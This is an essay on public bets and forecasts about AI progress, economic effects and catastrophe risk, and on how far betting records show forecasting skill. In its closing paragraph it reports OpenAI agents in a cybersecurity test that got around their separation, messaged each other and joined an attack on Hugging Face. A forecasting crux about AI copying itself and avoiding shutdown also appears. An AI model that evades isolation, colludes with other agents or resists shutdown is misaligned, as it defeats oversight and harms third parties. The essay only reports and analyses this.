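**Books and screenplays.** There is little sign of success here. The nearest evidence comes from Planned Obsolescence, where Cotra asked whether AI could make a long game of high literary quality from a one-paragraph prompt. She used two games she admired as the standard, and she and the two AI models that helped her agreed that AI clearly could not do this yet. Some visual novels (illustrated stories that the player reads and steers) were on sale as almost entirely AI-made, but she suspected that people had done more than write a short prompt. The judges will face the same uncertainty about how much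 people helped. For example, someone who has AI write a hundred novels and picks the best has arguably done an editor's job.

**Discoveries.** Brundage's case is stronger here than on the other two prize-level tasks. OpenAI's model found its Navier–Stokes proof in September. In October, the company released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, according to *AI #189*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. The solutions took an average of three hours of computing each at the level of OpenAI's Pro service. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. Marcus could also object that mathematics has no Nobel Prize and that settling an old question differs from changing how scientists think. A discovery in biology or physics would be harder to dispute. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude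 to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. He thought the share should have been over 95%, because he considered such a discovery clearly more likely than not. But Anthropic's employees aren't neutral, and the share of people who expect an event isn't its probability.

**Proofs.** AI has already produced long computer-checked proofs in Lean, but the bet covers other people's published proofs, which often skip steps that experts find obvious. Mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original wording, and Marcus and Brundage softened it after he discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had written the task. The AI will now get 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, which may rely only on results already in formal libraries or results that a limited amount of extra reading can connect to them. Marcus and Brundage haven't yet set that limit. The AI must get all 20 papers right, which it would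 do 36% of the time at 95% reliability per paper and 82% of the time at 99%.

### The 2022 offer to Musk

Four of the ten tasks go back to the offer that Marcus made to Elon Musk in 2022. Marcus listed five things he thought AI wouldn't be able to do by 2029:

- answer complicated questions about a film;
- do the same for a novel;
- work as a cook in a kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
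- turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would have won if AI passed three of the five tests, but he never replied to the offer. Matthew Barnett put the tests on Metaculus, and by June 2022 forecasts there already favored Musk. Astral Codex Ten remarked that anyone else with $500,000 to spare could expect to make money by taking Musk's side.

By January 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two of the tests before 2030, and a 90% chance for the proofs alone. They therefore expected Marcus to lose the bet he had offered Musk, but they expected him to win the one he made with Brundage. The odds favored Marcus much more in the Brundage bet because it ends two years earlier and requires AI to complete eight tasks instead of three, including at least one prize-level work or discovery.

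If Brundage wins, he and Marcus may still disagree about what the result means. They wrote that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. In 2026 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on individual tasks, however impressive, isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence. In their view, AGI means flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Since strong evidence needn't be sufficient, Marcus could consistently pay Brundage and still deny that AGI exists.

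Marcus also has a bet with Nathan Young, ending a year earlier, on the progress of Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) closes on December 31, 2026. In June 2025 its eight forecasters gave Marcus about a 66% chance and Young 27%.

### Mathematics papers by 2030

In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had already conceded one bet against fast AI progress, bet Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective mathematics journals. The computing must cost no more than $100,000 per paper. Besiroglu gets 3-to-1 odds, so both sides break even if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding.

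OpenAI's October results make Besiroglu's side look much better than it did in 2025. If three hours of computing is typical, the $100,000 limit probably won't be the obstacle. But besides solving an open problem, an *Annals* paper has to explain the argument and why it matters. In August, several people told Cotra that AI couldn't yet do that well enough to write a paper alone. Besiroglu has until 2030 for this to improve.

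Litt is the judge of a separate bet listed by Taylor. If he says on December 31, 2030 that AI has not yet generated any interesting mathematical research, Michael Druggan will pay $1,000 to an X user called Ludwig. If Litt says it has, Ludwig will pay Druggan the same amount. The bet relies on one expert's opinion instead of long resolution criteria. Because "any interesting research" is a far lower standard than the *Annals*, Litt could rule for Druggan and still win his own bet.

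### The Turing test and Metaculus's AGI dates

The oldest of these bets dates from 2002, when Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000, and the total will go to the winner's chosen charity. Three judges will each hold a two-hour typed conversation with the program and with each of three people. To pass, the program must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it as at least as human as two of the three people.

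In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the model was told to play a character. That result favors Kurzweil, but two hours is far longer than most Turing tests last, and it gives a judge time to test the program's memory, return to earlier answers and look for contradictions.

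A Turing test is also part of both of Metaculus's long-running questions on when AGI will arrive. For "weakly general AI", one system must:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs;
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading;
- do as well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, as the top quarter of students;
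- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all of its rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, on the "first general AI system", requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, score highly on MMLU and on interview-level programming problems, and be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions using a robot.

In both questions, one system has to meet every requirement, so the date depends on whichever requirement takes longest. For the harder question, that is probably the robot, since language models have done well on exams for years. For the easier one, the main delay may be finding someone willing to run an unfashionable set of tests on a single system. A forecaster can therefore think AI is improving quickly and still give a late date.

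The forecast dates have often moved earlier when new models were released. In the spring of 2022, as several companies announced stronger systems, the median for weakly general AI moved from the early 2040s to around 2030. In the year after GPT-4 came out, it was about 2026. By late July 2026 it had moved later, to August 2028, and the median for the harder question was October 2032.

Forecast dates can move later even when forecasters haven't become more skeptical. If someone always thinks there is a 10% chance that the criteria will be met in the coming year, their median will always be about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without success. It moves earlier only when new evidence shortens the forecast wait by more than the time that has passed.

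### Bets on the economy

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, published in February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer challenged Alexander to bet on economic statistics, because he thinks arguments over the definition of AGI let people move the goalposts. He distrusts all forecasts of dramatic change from AI and considers "tomorrow will be mostly like today" the safest assumption. The failed predictions he cites include one by a geneticist who told deBoer's high school class in 1998 that the Human Genome Project would make doctors unnecessary within ten years.

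Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces his 17 conditions, all of which must hold on February 14, 2029 for him to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, the S&P 500 share index must not have fallen by more than 60% or risen by more than 225%, and no more than 35% of jobs in professional and business services may have disappeared. In April 2026 the traders on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* thought these five were among the likeliest to fail:

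| Condition for deBoer to win | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Output is between 30% lower and 35% higher than in February 2026, after inflation | 86% |
| Combined jobs for programmers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers fall by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Productivity rises by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
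| No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |

If these five conditions were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be only 34%. In February, traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning on all 17 conditions, so they evidently expected the conditions to fail together or not at all. A very disruptive AI would cause several of them to fail at once.

One condition could fail without any such disruption, because deBoer didn't say whether he meant the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' few major job groups or its hundreds of narrow occupations. A major group is very unlikely to lose half its jobs in three years, but a small occupation might. One trader mentioned interpreters and translators, whose work AI already does fairly well.

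Others thought the limits were too generous. Output could grow by more than 10% a year without breaking the 35% limit, which would be exceptionally fast growth for a rich country. The productivity limit is tighter, at about 6% a year, but that is still more than double the 2.7% growth deBoer cites for 2025, which was itself nearly double the previous decade's average. In a comment on Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer explained that he set the limits so wide because he had trouble finding thresholds that wouldn't make him lose because of a disaster unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic, when unemployment reached about 15%.

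DeBoer and Alexander have not agreed on a bet. According to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander asked for ten years instead of three. DeBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. He was referring to Dario Amodei's warnings about jobs, which TBPN describes as a claim that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. Amodei's best-known forecast, from 2025, was narrower, covering half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years.

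Alexander's published views fit a longer bet. In 2025 he wrote that AI would be *able* to replace more than half of humans within five years, which leaves open how quickly employers would use it. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, describes an explosion of progress that falls between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after the AI Futures Project's February 2026 revision. Someone who holds those views could expect deBoer to win in February 2029. Kling, an economist, holds similar views. He gives deBoer about a 60% chance over three years, but thinks that many or all of the limits will break within six or eight.

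Vasco Grilo and David Manheim did agree on a bet about unemployment. According to *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo 2025), Grilo staked $2,000 against Manheim's $1,000 that the American unemployment rate would stay below 8% in 2027, so he breaks even if the probability of that is 67%. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher, commented that he would probably take Grilo's side, because AI would have to replace workers faster than they could find other jobs in a growing economy. An 8% threshold is a more sensitive test than deBoer's 18%, but unemployment has passed 8% in ordinary recessions, so Manheim could win without AI having much to do with it.

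Bryan Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy enormously but doesn't know whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if world output in any year reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the chance of either outcome is about 17%. To quadruple, output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year for 20 years, more than twice its usual pace.

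Caplan will judge the result and has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as output from factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes. Karnofsky wins if it is "plausible" that output passed either threshold, which partly makes up for having his opponent as the judge.

### Why a pessimist has to be paid first

Karnofsky could collect after a disaster that halved the world economy, but a person who expects human extinction gains nothing from an ordinary bet, because nobody would be left to collect. The optimist can instead pay the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist pays back more if the world survives.

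In 2024, Greg Colbourn and Vasco Grilo made a bet about human extinction by the end of 2027. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing catastrophe. Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they will pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses. Ignoring what the money could earn in the meantime, Colbourn breaks even on average if the chance of extinction by then is 50%.

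Grilo's main risk is that Colbourn won't pay. Grilo estimated that global shares would turn his €10,000 into about €12,000 over the same period, after inflation, so he needed a 60% chance of getting the €20,000. He expected to receive about 90% of it. Colbourn couldn't easily guarantee payment. Locking €20,000 in an account when the bet began would have left him with €10,000 less to use than if he had never bet, which would have defeated the purpose. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't hold up in court. Grilo therefore had to rely on Colbourn's reputation.

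Critics said Colbourn had made a bad deal even given his own beliefs. Doubling money in three years and eight months amounts to about 21% interest a year above inflation. An ordinary loan usually has a much lower rate, and he wouldn't have to repay that after the end of the world either. Colbourn replied that banks had turned him down because his income was irregular, and that his loans backed by cryptocurrency cost about 10% and required collateral. He also hoped that his investments would more than double. But his main reason was to publicize how seriously he took the danger, so the terms are a poor guide to the exact probability he gave to extinction.

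Caplan used the same arrangement in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid up front, and Yudkowsky pays him back if humans are still living on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced that Colbourn had accepted the same terms. Caplan paid him $250 and expects $500 back, adjusted for inflation. If Caplan wins, he would double his money in less than four years instead of twelve. He also wrote that he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and argued that anyone who took such a forecast seriously would. That argument is weak when lenders demand an income or collateral, and people who expect a disaster may prefer to spend their time and money on preventing it.

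If humanity survives to the end of 2027, that will favor Grilo's view over a 50% forecast of extinction by about 2 to 1, though nobody could record the result if humanity went extinct.

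## What a record of bets can and cannot show

Bryan Caplan defended public bets years before he made any about AI. In *What's In the Name?*, he argues that a bet turns vague language into a precise statement and shows how far two people disagree about it. He also thinks a long betting record is one of the best guides to whom to believe. In Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), he swears to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant" whenever someone challenges him.

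Making bets and forecasts about AI has led some people to refine their claims. Marcus and Brundage softened their task on mathematical proofs after Daniel Litt objected to it, and Christiano checked old Olympiad problems and medal cutoffs before settling on a probability. But betting doesn't guarantee such care. Barnett bet on the MATH benchmark without having read its problems.

Alex Tabarrok, the economist who can hear appeals in Caplan's exam bet, argues that betting gives forecasters an incentive to be accurate. In 2012 Nate Silver, who ran a statistical election model at The New York Times, offered to bet one of his critics that Barack Obama would win. The newspaper's public editor objected that this would make Silver look partisan. In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), Tabarrok replied that a bet at the right odds does the opposite. Silver's model made Obama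 the favorite by between 3 and 4 to 1, so at those odds Silver should have been willing to take either side, even one chosen by a coin toss. The newspaper could even have bet part of his salary without telling him which side he was on. He would then have cared only about being accurate. Tabarrok called a bet a tax on bullshit because people who don't know what they are talking about lose more on average.

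No AI bettor has gone that far. Although the stakes made errors costly, the bettors weren't neutral. They all chose their own sides, and some had public reputations as optimists or skeptics to protect.

### Objections to betting

Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, feared that shaming scholars into betting would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, on the blog Bet On It, that the norm taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer good criticism. That description fits Musk, who repeated his forecast of superhuman AI with a later date and more certainty. It fits Marcus's hedged 2022 remark about diminishing returns less well, since the remark was worth making even though it was too vague to bet on.

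Cowen also argued that people's investments are their real bets. Caplan replied that an index fund combines bets on economic policy, growth and much else, and reflects them only to the extent that they affect share prices. Tabarrok added, in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, that there are far more possible futures than assets. An investor can bet on demand for AI chips by buying Nvidia shares, but no share pays out when an AI understands a new novel.

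Cowen's strongest point is that small personal bets resemble loyalty to a sports team, because people can afford to lose the money and may simply enjoy taking a side. Several AI bets look like this. The money in Marcus and Brundage's bet goes to charity, and Colbourn bet on human extinction mainly to publicize the danger. Tabarrok concedes that a bet needn't reveal what someone believes. The economics writer Noah Smith once arranged bets with two people so that he couldn't lose. But Tabarrok thinks such arrangements are rare and says the evidence shows that even small bets change what people say.

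After losing a bet to Caplan about unemployment, Cowen objected that betting puts the winner in a celebratory mood, which worsens discussion. Caplan replied in *What a Bet Shows*, on Bet On It, that nobody has time to weigh every commentator's arguments, so readers need to know who has been accurate. Alexander's victory post about image generators supports Cowen, since he claimed "mastery" after winning a bet about five pictures. Barnett's account of how he came to expect to lose was much more informative than Alexander's account of winning.

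### Who makes the bets

Caplan advises readers to ignore pundits who won't bet. A writer at Econlib objects that people may refuse a dare out of politeness rather than fear. Some people also work under rules against betting, and an editor at The New York Times said in 2012 that he wouldn't want betting to become newsroom practice. A refusal to bet is therefore weak evidence that someone doubts their own claim.

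People who bet about AI are an unusual group. Many read the same blogs and forums, and some have bet on both sides. Barnett and Besiroglu, the skeptics in the seven-milestone bet, studied AI trends for a living, and both later bet on fast progress. Their defeat shows that they misread benchmarks they accepted as evidence, but it is much weaker evidence about skeptics who would never have accepted an MMLU score as a measure of intelligence.

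The questions are also selective, because two people can bet only where they disagree about an outcome but agree on how to check it. Bets therefore tend to be about things that are easy to check, such as exam scores, revenue and unemployment. Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up betting on AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad for this reason, though Christiano thought it had little to do with their main dispute.

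Tournaments and surveys avoid part of this problem, but they still depend on volunteers, and some of AI's best-known critics would have no reason to take part.

### Critics who don't give dates

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, are among those critics. In a 2021 paper with two colleagues, they coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" and warned that large language models absorb prejudice from their training data, use a lot of energy, and produce fluent text that readers mistake for the work of a mind. As of October 2026, neither appears to have published a forecast of what AI will or won't be able to do by a particular date.

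Bender's most famous argument is about what is possible in principle. In 2020 she and the linguist Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus can keep up small talk, but it can't give useful advice when an islander asks for help with an angry bear, because it has never connected the words with real things. Bender told TIME that anyone who expects a machine-learning system to learn what isn't in its training data is "expecting magic".

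No result could settle a bet on that claim unless both sides first agreed how to distinguish learning something new from recombining what is in the training data. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem wasn't in the training data, because nobody had solved the problem before, but Bender could reply that the mathematics used in the proof was.

*AI 2027* invited people who disagreed to say so publicly, so that everyone could see years later who was right. Bender and Hanna (2025) read out the invitation in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast, and turned it down. Alex Hanna, the research director at Gebru's institute, said she didn't want to debate people if she thought all their assumptions were absurd. She had already called the numbers used by the circle around *AI 2027* "completely made up". Bender said they would ridicule the scenario instead.

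This refusal fits their other views. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender thinks companies don't use "AI" to mean a coherent set of technologies. She is also more concerned about immediate risks than about harm to humanity as a whole. If she is right about the word, a question about when "AI" will do something has no clear subject.

But some of their claims can be checked. In the same episode, Hanna doubted the scenario's figure for the next big training run because she thought Microsoft and other companies were already scaling back their data centers. A year later, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest 77% more in 2026 than in 2025. Hanna was describing the present, so nobody can score her remark as a forecast. If she had made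 it a forecast, she would probably have been wrong, and her listeners would have learned from the error.

Hanna has also made a claim that would make a good bet. The website for The AI Con, her book with Bender, quotes her warning in October 2024 about employers who buy AI tools, lay off full-time workers and hire them back for less money. Grilo and Manheim's bet on the unemployment rate would not capture this, because a translator rehired at half the pay still has a job. Critics who never bet can still improve the questions others bet on by pointing out harms that the usual statistics leave out.

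Some harsh critics do commit themselves to more. In *AI Bubble 2027*, published on Where's Your Ed At, the technology writer Ed Zitron calls the *AI 2027* writers cowards for using invented company names. He also sets out the conditions he believes will burst the AI bubble. His doubts are about money, so readers can check them against company accounts, which they can't do with Bender's argument about meaning.

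### Probabilities of catastrophe

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and posted a warning about AI. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post set off a panic among people who hadn't known that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on such figures.

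They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only a few ways. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents involving similar drivers, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a huge one, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which forecasters ask others to trust because of their record.

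Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. The other forecaster is better, but readers would need about a hundred million scored forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in log scores, and about a trillion with Brier scores. So many are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores on those events differ very little.

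This is a good argument against trusting a record to tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but it is weaker against estimates of 20%. If a forecaster habitually gave a 20% chance to things that almost never happen, twenty such forecasts would usually expose the habit, because if the forecasts were well calibrated, all twenty events would fail to happen only about 1% of the time. But those forecasts would have to be about ordinary events, and a forecaster who is reliable about elections might not be reliable about superintelligence. The lack of similar cases is therefore the more serious problem for high estimates.

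Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates of extinction risk are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Because the log score has no lower limit, an unsure forecaster also has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict AI development carry the burden of proof. In their view, a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation based on more than a guess.

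Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied in defense of the forecasters. Molly Hickman worked at Metaculus and, before that, at the Forecasting Research Institute. She pointed out that everyone makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asked by how much. Readers interpret words like "negligible" differently, whereas a number can be compared with other numbers and revised.

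Her best example is the war in Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question on a Russian invasion on December 11, 2021. The forecast was 34% four days later, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. Two days before the jump to 70%, Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. This shows that forecasters can be useful about an unusual event. But the answer came within eleven weeks and they could watch troops gathering at the border, two advantages they would not have in a forecast about 2100.

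Hickman also showed how people can use numbers to find where they disagree. She imagined one person who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance and a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and who raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These estimates are inconsistent, because the first two imply that the chance of extinction after an attack is at most one in ten thousand. Her mistake supports her case for using numbers, since nobody could have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely".

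Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and agree that success at forecasting some is evidence of skill at forecasting others. Hickman thinks the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less to policymakers than the warning signs that forecasters identify on the way. The two sides disagree about whether a good record on milestones is a reason to trust someone's estimate of catastrophic risk. The 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, which gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support on that point.

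### When the benchmark is faulty

A milestone forecast can come true because a system passes a test, even if the system lacks the ability the test stands for. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "parity" with humans before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity as doing well on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They say exam scores don't even predict whether AI will replace workers.

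Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that AI Digest's survey and *AI 2027* had both used. OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

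These faults affect how to interpret the 2025 results. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. The median respondent in AI Digest's survey expected 88%, and the best actual score was 80.9%. The forecast was still wrong, because it was for the published score. But the plateau near 81% that puzzled Epoch AI's analyst may partly reflect the tests rather than the models. The leak had the opposite effect and raised scores, since a model that remembers the official solution can pass a test that rejects every other correct one.

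The faulty tests are a weaker excuse for *AI 2027*, because the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the level at which those tests would have become the main obstacle.

FrontierMath has had similar trouble. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of its problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, one of its most accurate, and the published result was 40.7%. If some answer keys were wrong, the best model probably knew more mathematics than 40.7% suggested, and the score may have been a poor measure of its ability. Finding out how much more it knew would require running the 2025 models on the corrected problems.

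### Ten wins from one model

Caplan agrees that one bet proves little, but he says that someone who wins ten bets out of ten "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment". This is true only if the ten bets are separate tests.

Suppose an extrapolator gives ten milestones a 70% chance each, a skeptic gives each 40%, and all ten happen. If the milestones are independent, the results favor the extrapolator by about 270 to 1. If all ten depend on one new model and would happen or fail together, the results favor the extrapolator by only 1.75 to 1, the same as for a single milestone.

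Real cases fall between these extremes. When every pair of outcomes has the same correlation *ρ*, an average over *n* outcomes is about as informative as an average over

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With ten outcomes and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 2.7 independent tests. With a correlation of 0.5, it is fewer than two.

Many results since 2021 depend on a few events, and two of those events account for seven results. GPT-4 raised the MMLU score above the forecasts for 2023, got an A on Caplan's midterm, answered the questions in Alexander's post about Marcus, and led Barnett to concede. The 2025 Olympiad medals settled Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecast, one question in the 2022 tournament, and one of Barnett's milestones. Skeptics' records have the same weakness. Most of Brooks's dates for driverless taxis depend on the progress of one company, Waymo.

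Caplan's own record is more varied. His bets on Metaculus include India's fertility rate and climate change as well as AI, and a surprise in one of these areas usually has little effect on the others. But the more varied a record is, the less of it concerns AI. A reader deciding whom to trust about AI has to choose between many bets on varied subjects and a few on AI that tend to be won or lost together.

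A practical remedy is to score results by event and by year. Ten correct predictions about benchmarks in 2023 amount to one or two independent tests. Ten spread evenly over five years amount to more, but still fewer than ten, because a trend can also persist from one year to the next.

### Twenty-two people look for a decisive question

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions that would settle more of the dispute about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The worried participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective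 altruism movement. Neither group was a random sample of its side.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They were looking for what the institute calls cruxes, which are questions that should be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

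| Median estimate | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

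The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but the discussion may not have been the cause. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

To measure a crux, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely an event was and what they would believe if it did or didn't happen. In one illustration, a skeptic starts with a 1% estimate of catastrophe and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the skeptic's estimate of catastrophe rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The institute counts a question like this as fairly informative, yet even if the event happens, the skeptic's estimate of catastrophe stays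 far below 20%.

The best question that both groups shared was whether METR, or a similar organization, would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of participants were 22.7 points apart, and the answer was expected to narrow that gap by roughly 5%, to about 21.5 points. The institute suggests that small reductions are to be expected, because two people who knew of one question that would resolve most of their disagreement would probably disagree less already.

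Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress were not strong cruxes, so results from MMLU to the Olympiad wouldn't have moved either group very far on risk. Skeptics looked for evidence of deadly new technologies or AI systems actually seeking power. The worried group cared more about whether researchers were learning to make AI follow human intentions. One question informative for both groups was whether people they respected would change their minds.

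The skeptics approached these questions assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. Each group relied on a base rate, and no forecast that resolves by 2030 can show which one applies.

The two groups agreed more on what to do than on the probabilities. One skeptic said that a 1% risk was high. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that reasoning because it lets a guess at a small probability justify drastic policies.

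The shared crux may be tested before 2030. In August 2026 METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Researchers had kept the agents separate, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. The skeptics had said this kind of real-world demonstration would persuade them more than theory, though it isn't clear that the incident meets the wording of the question. The institute doesn't appear to have asked the 22 participants whether the incident changed their estimates.
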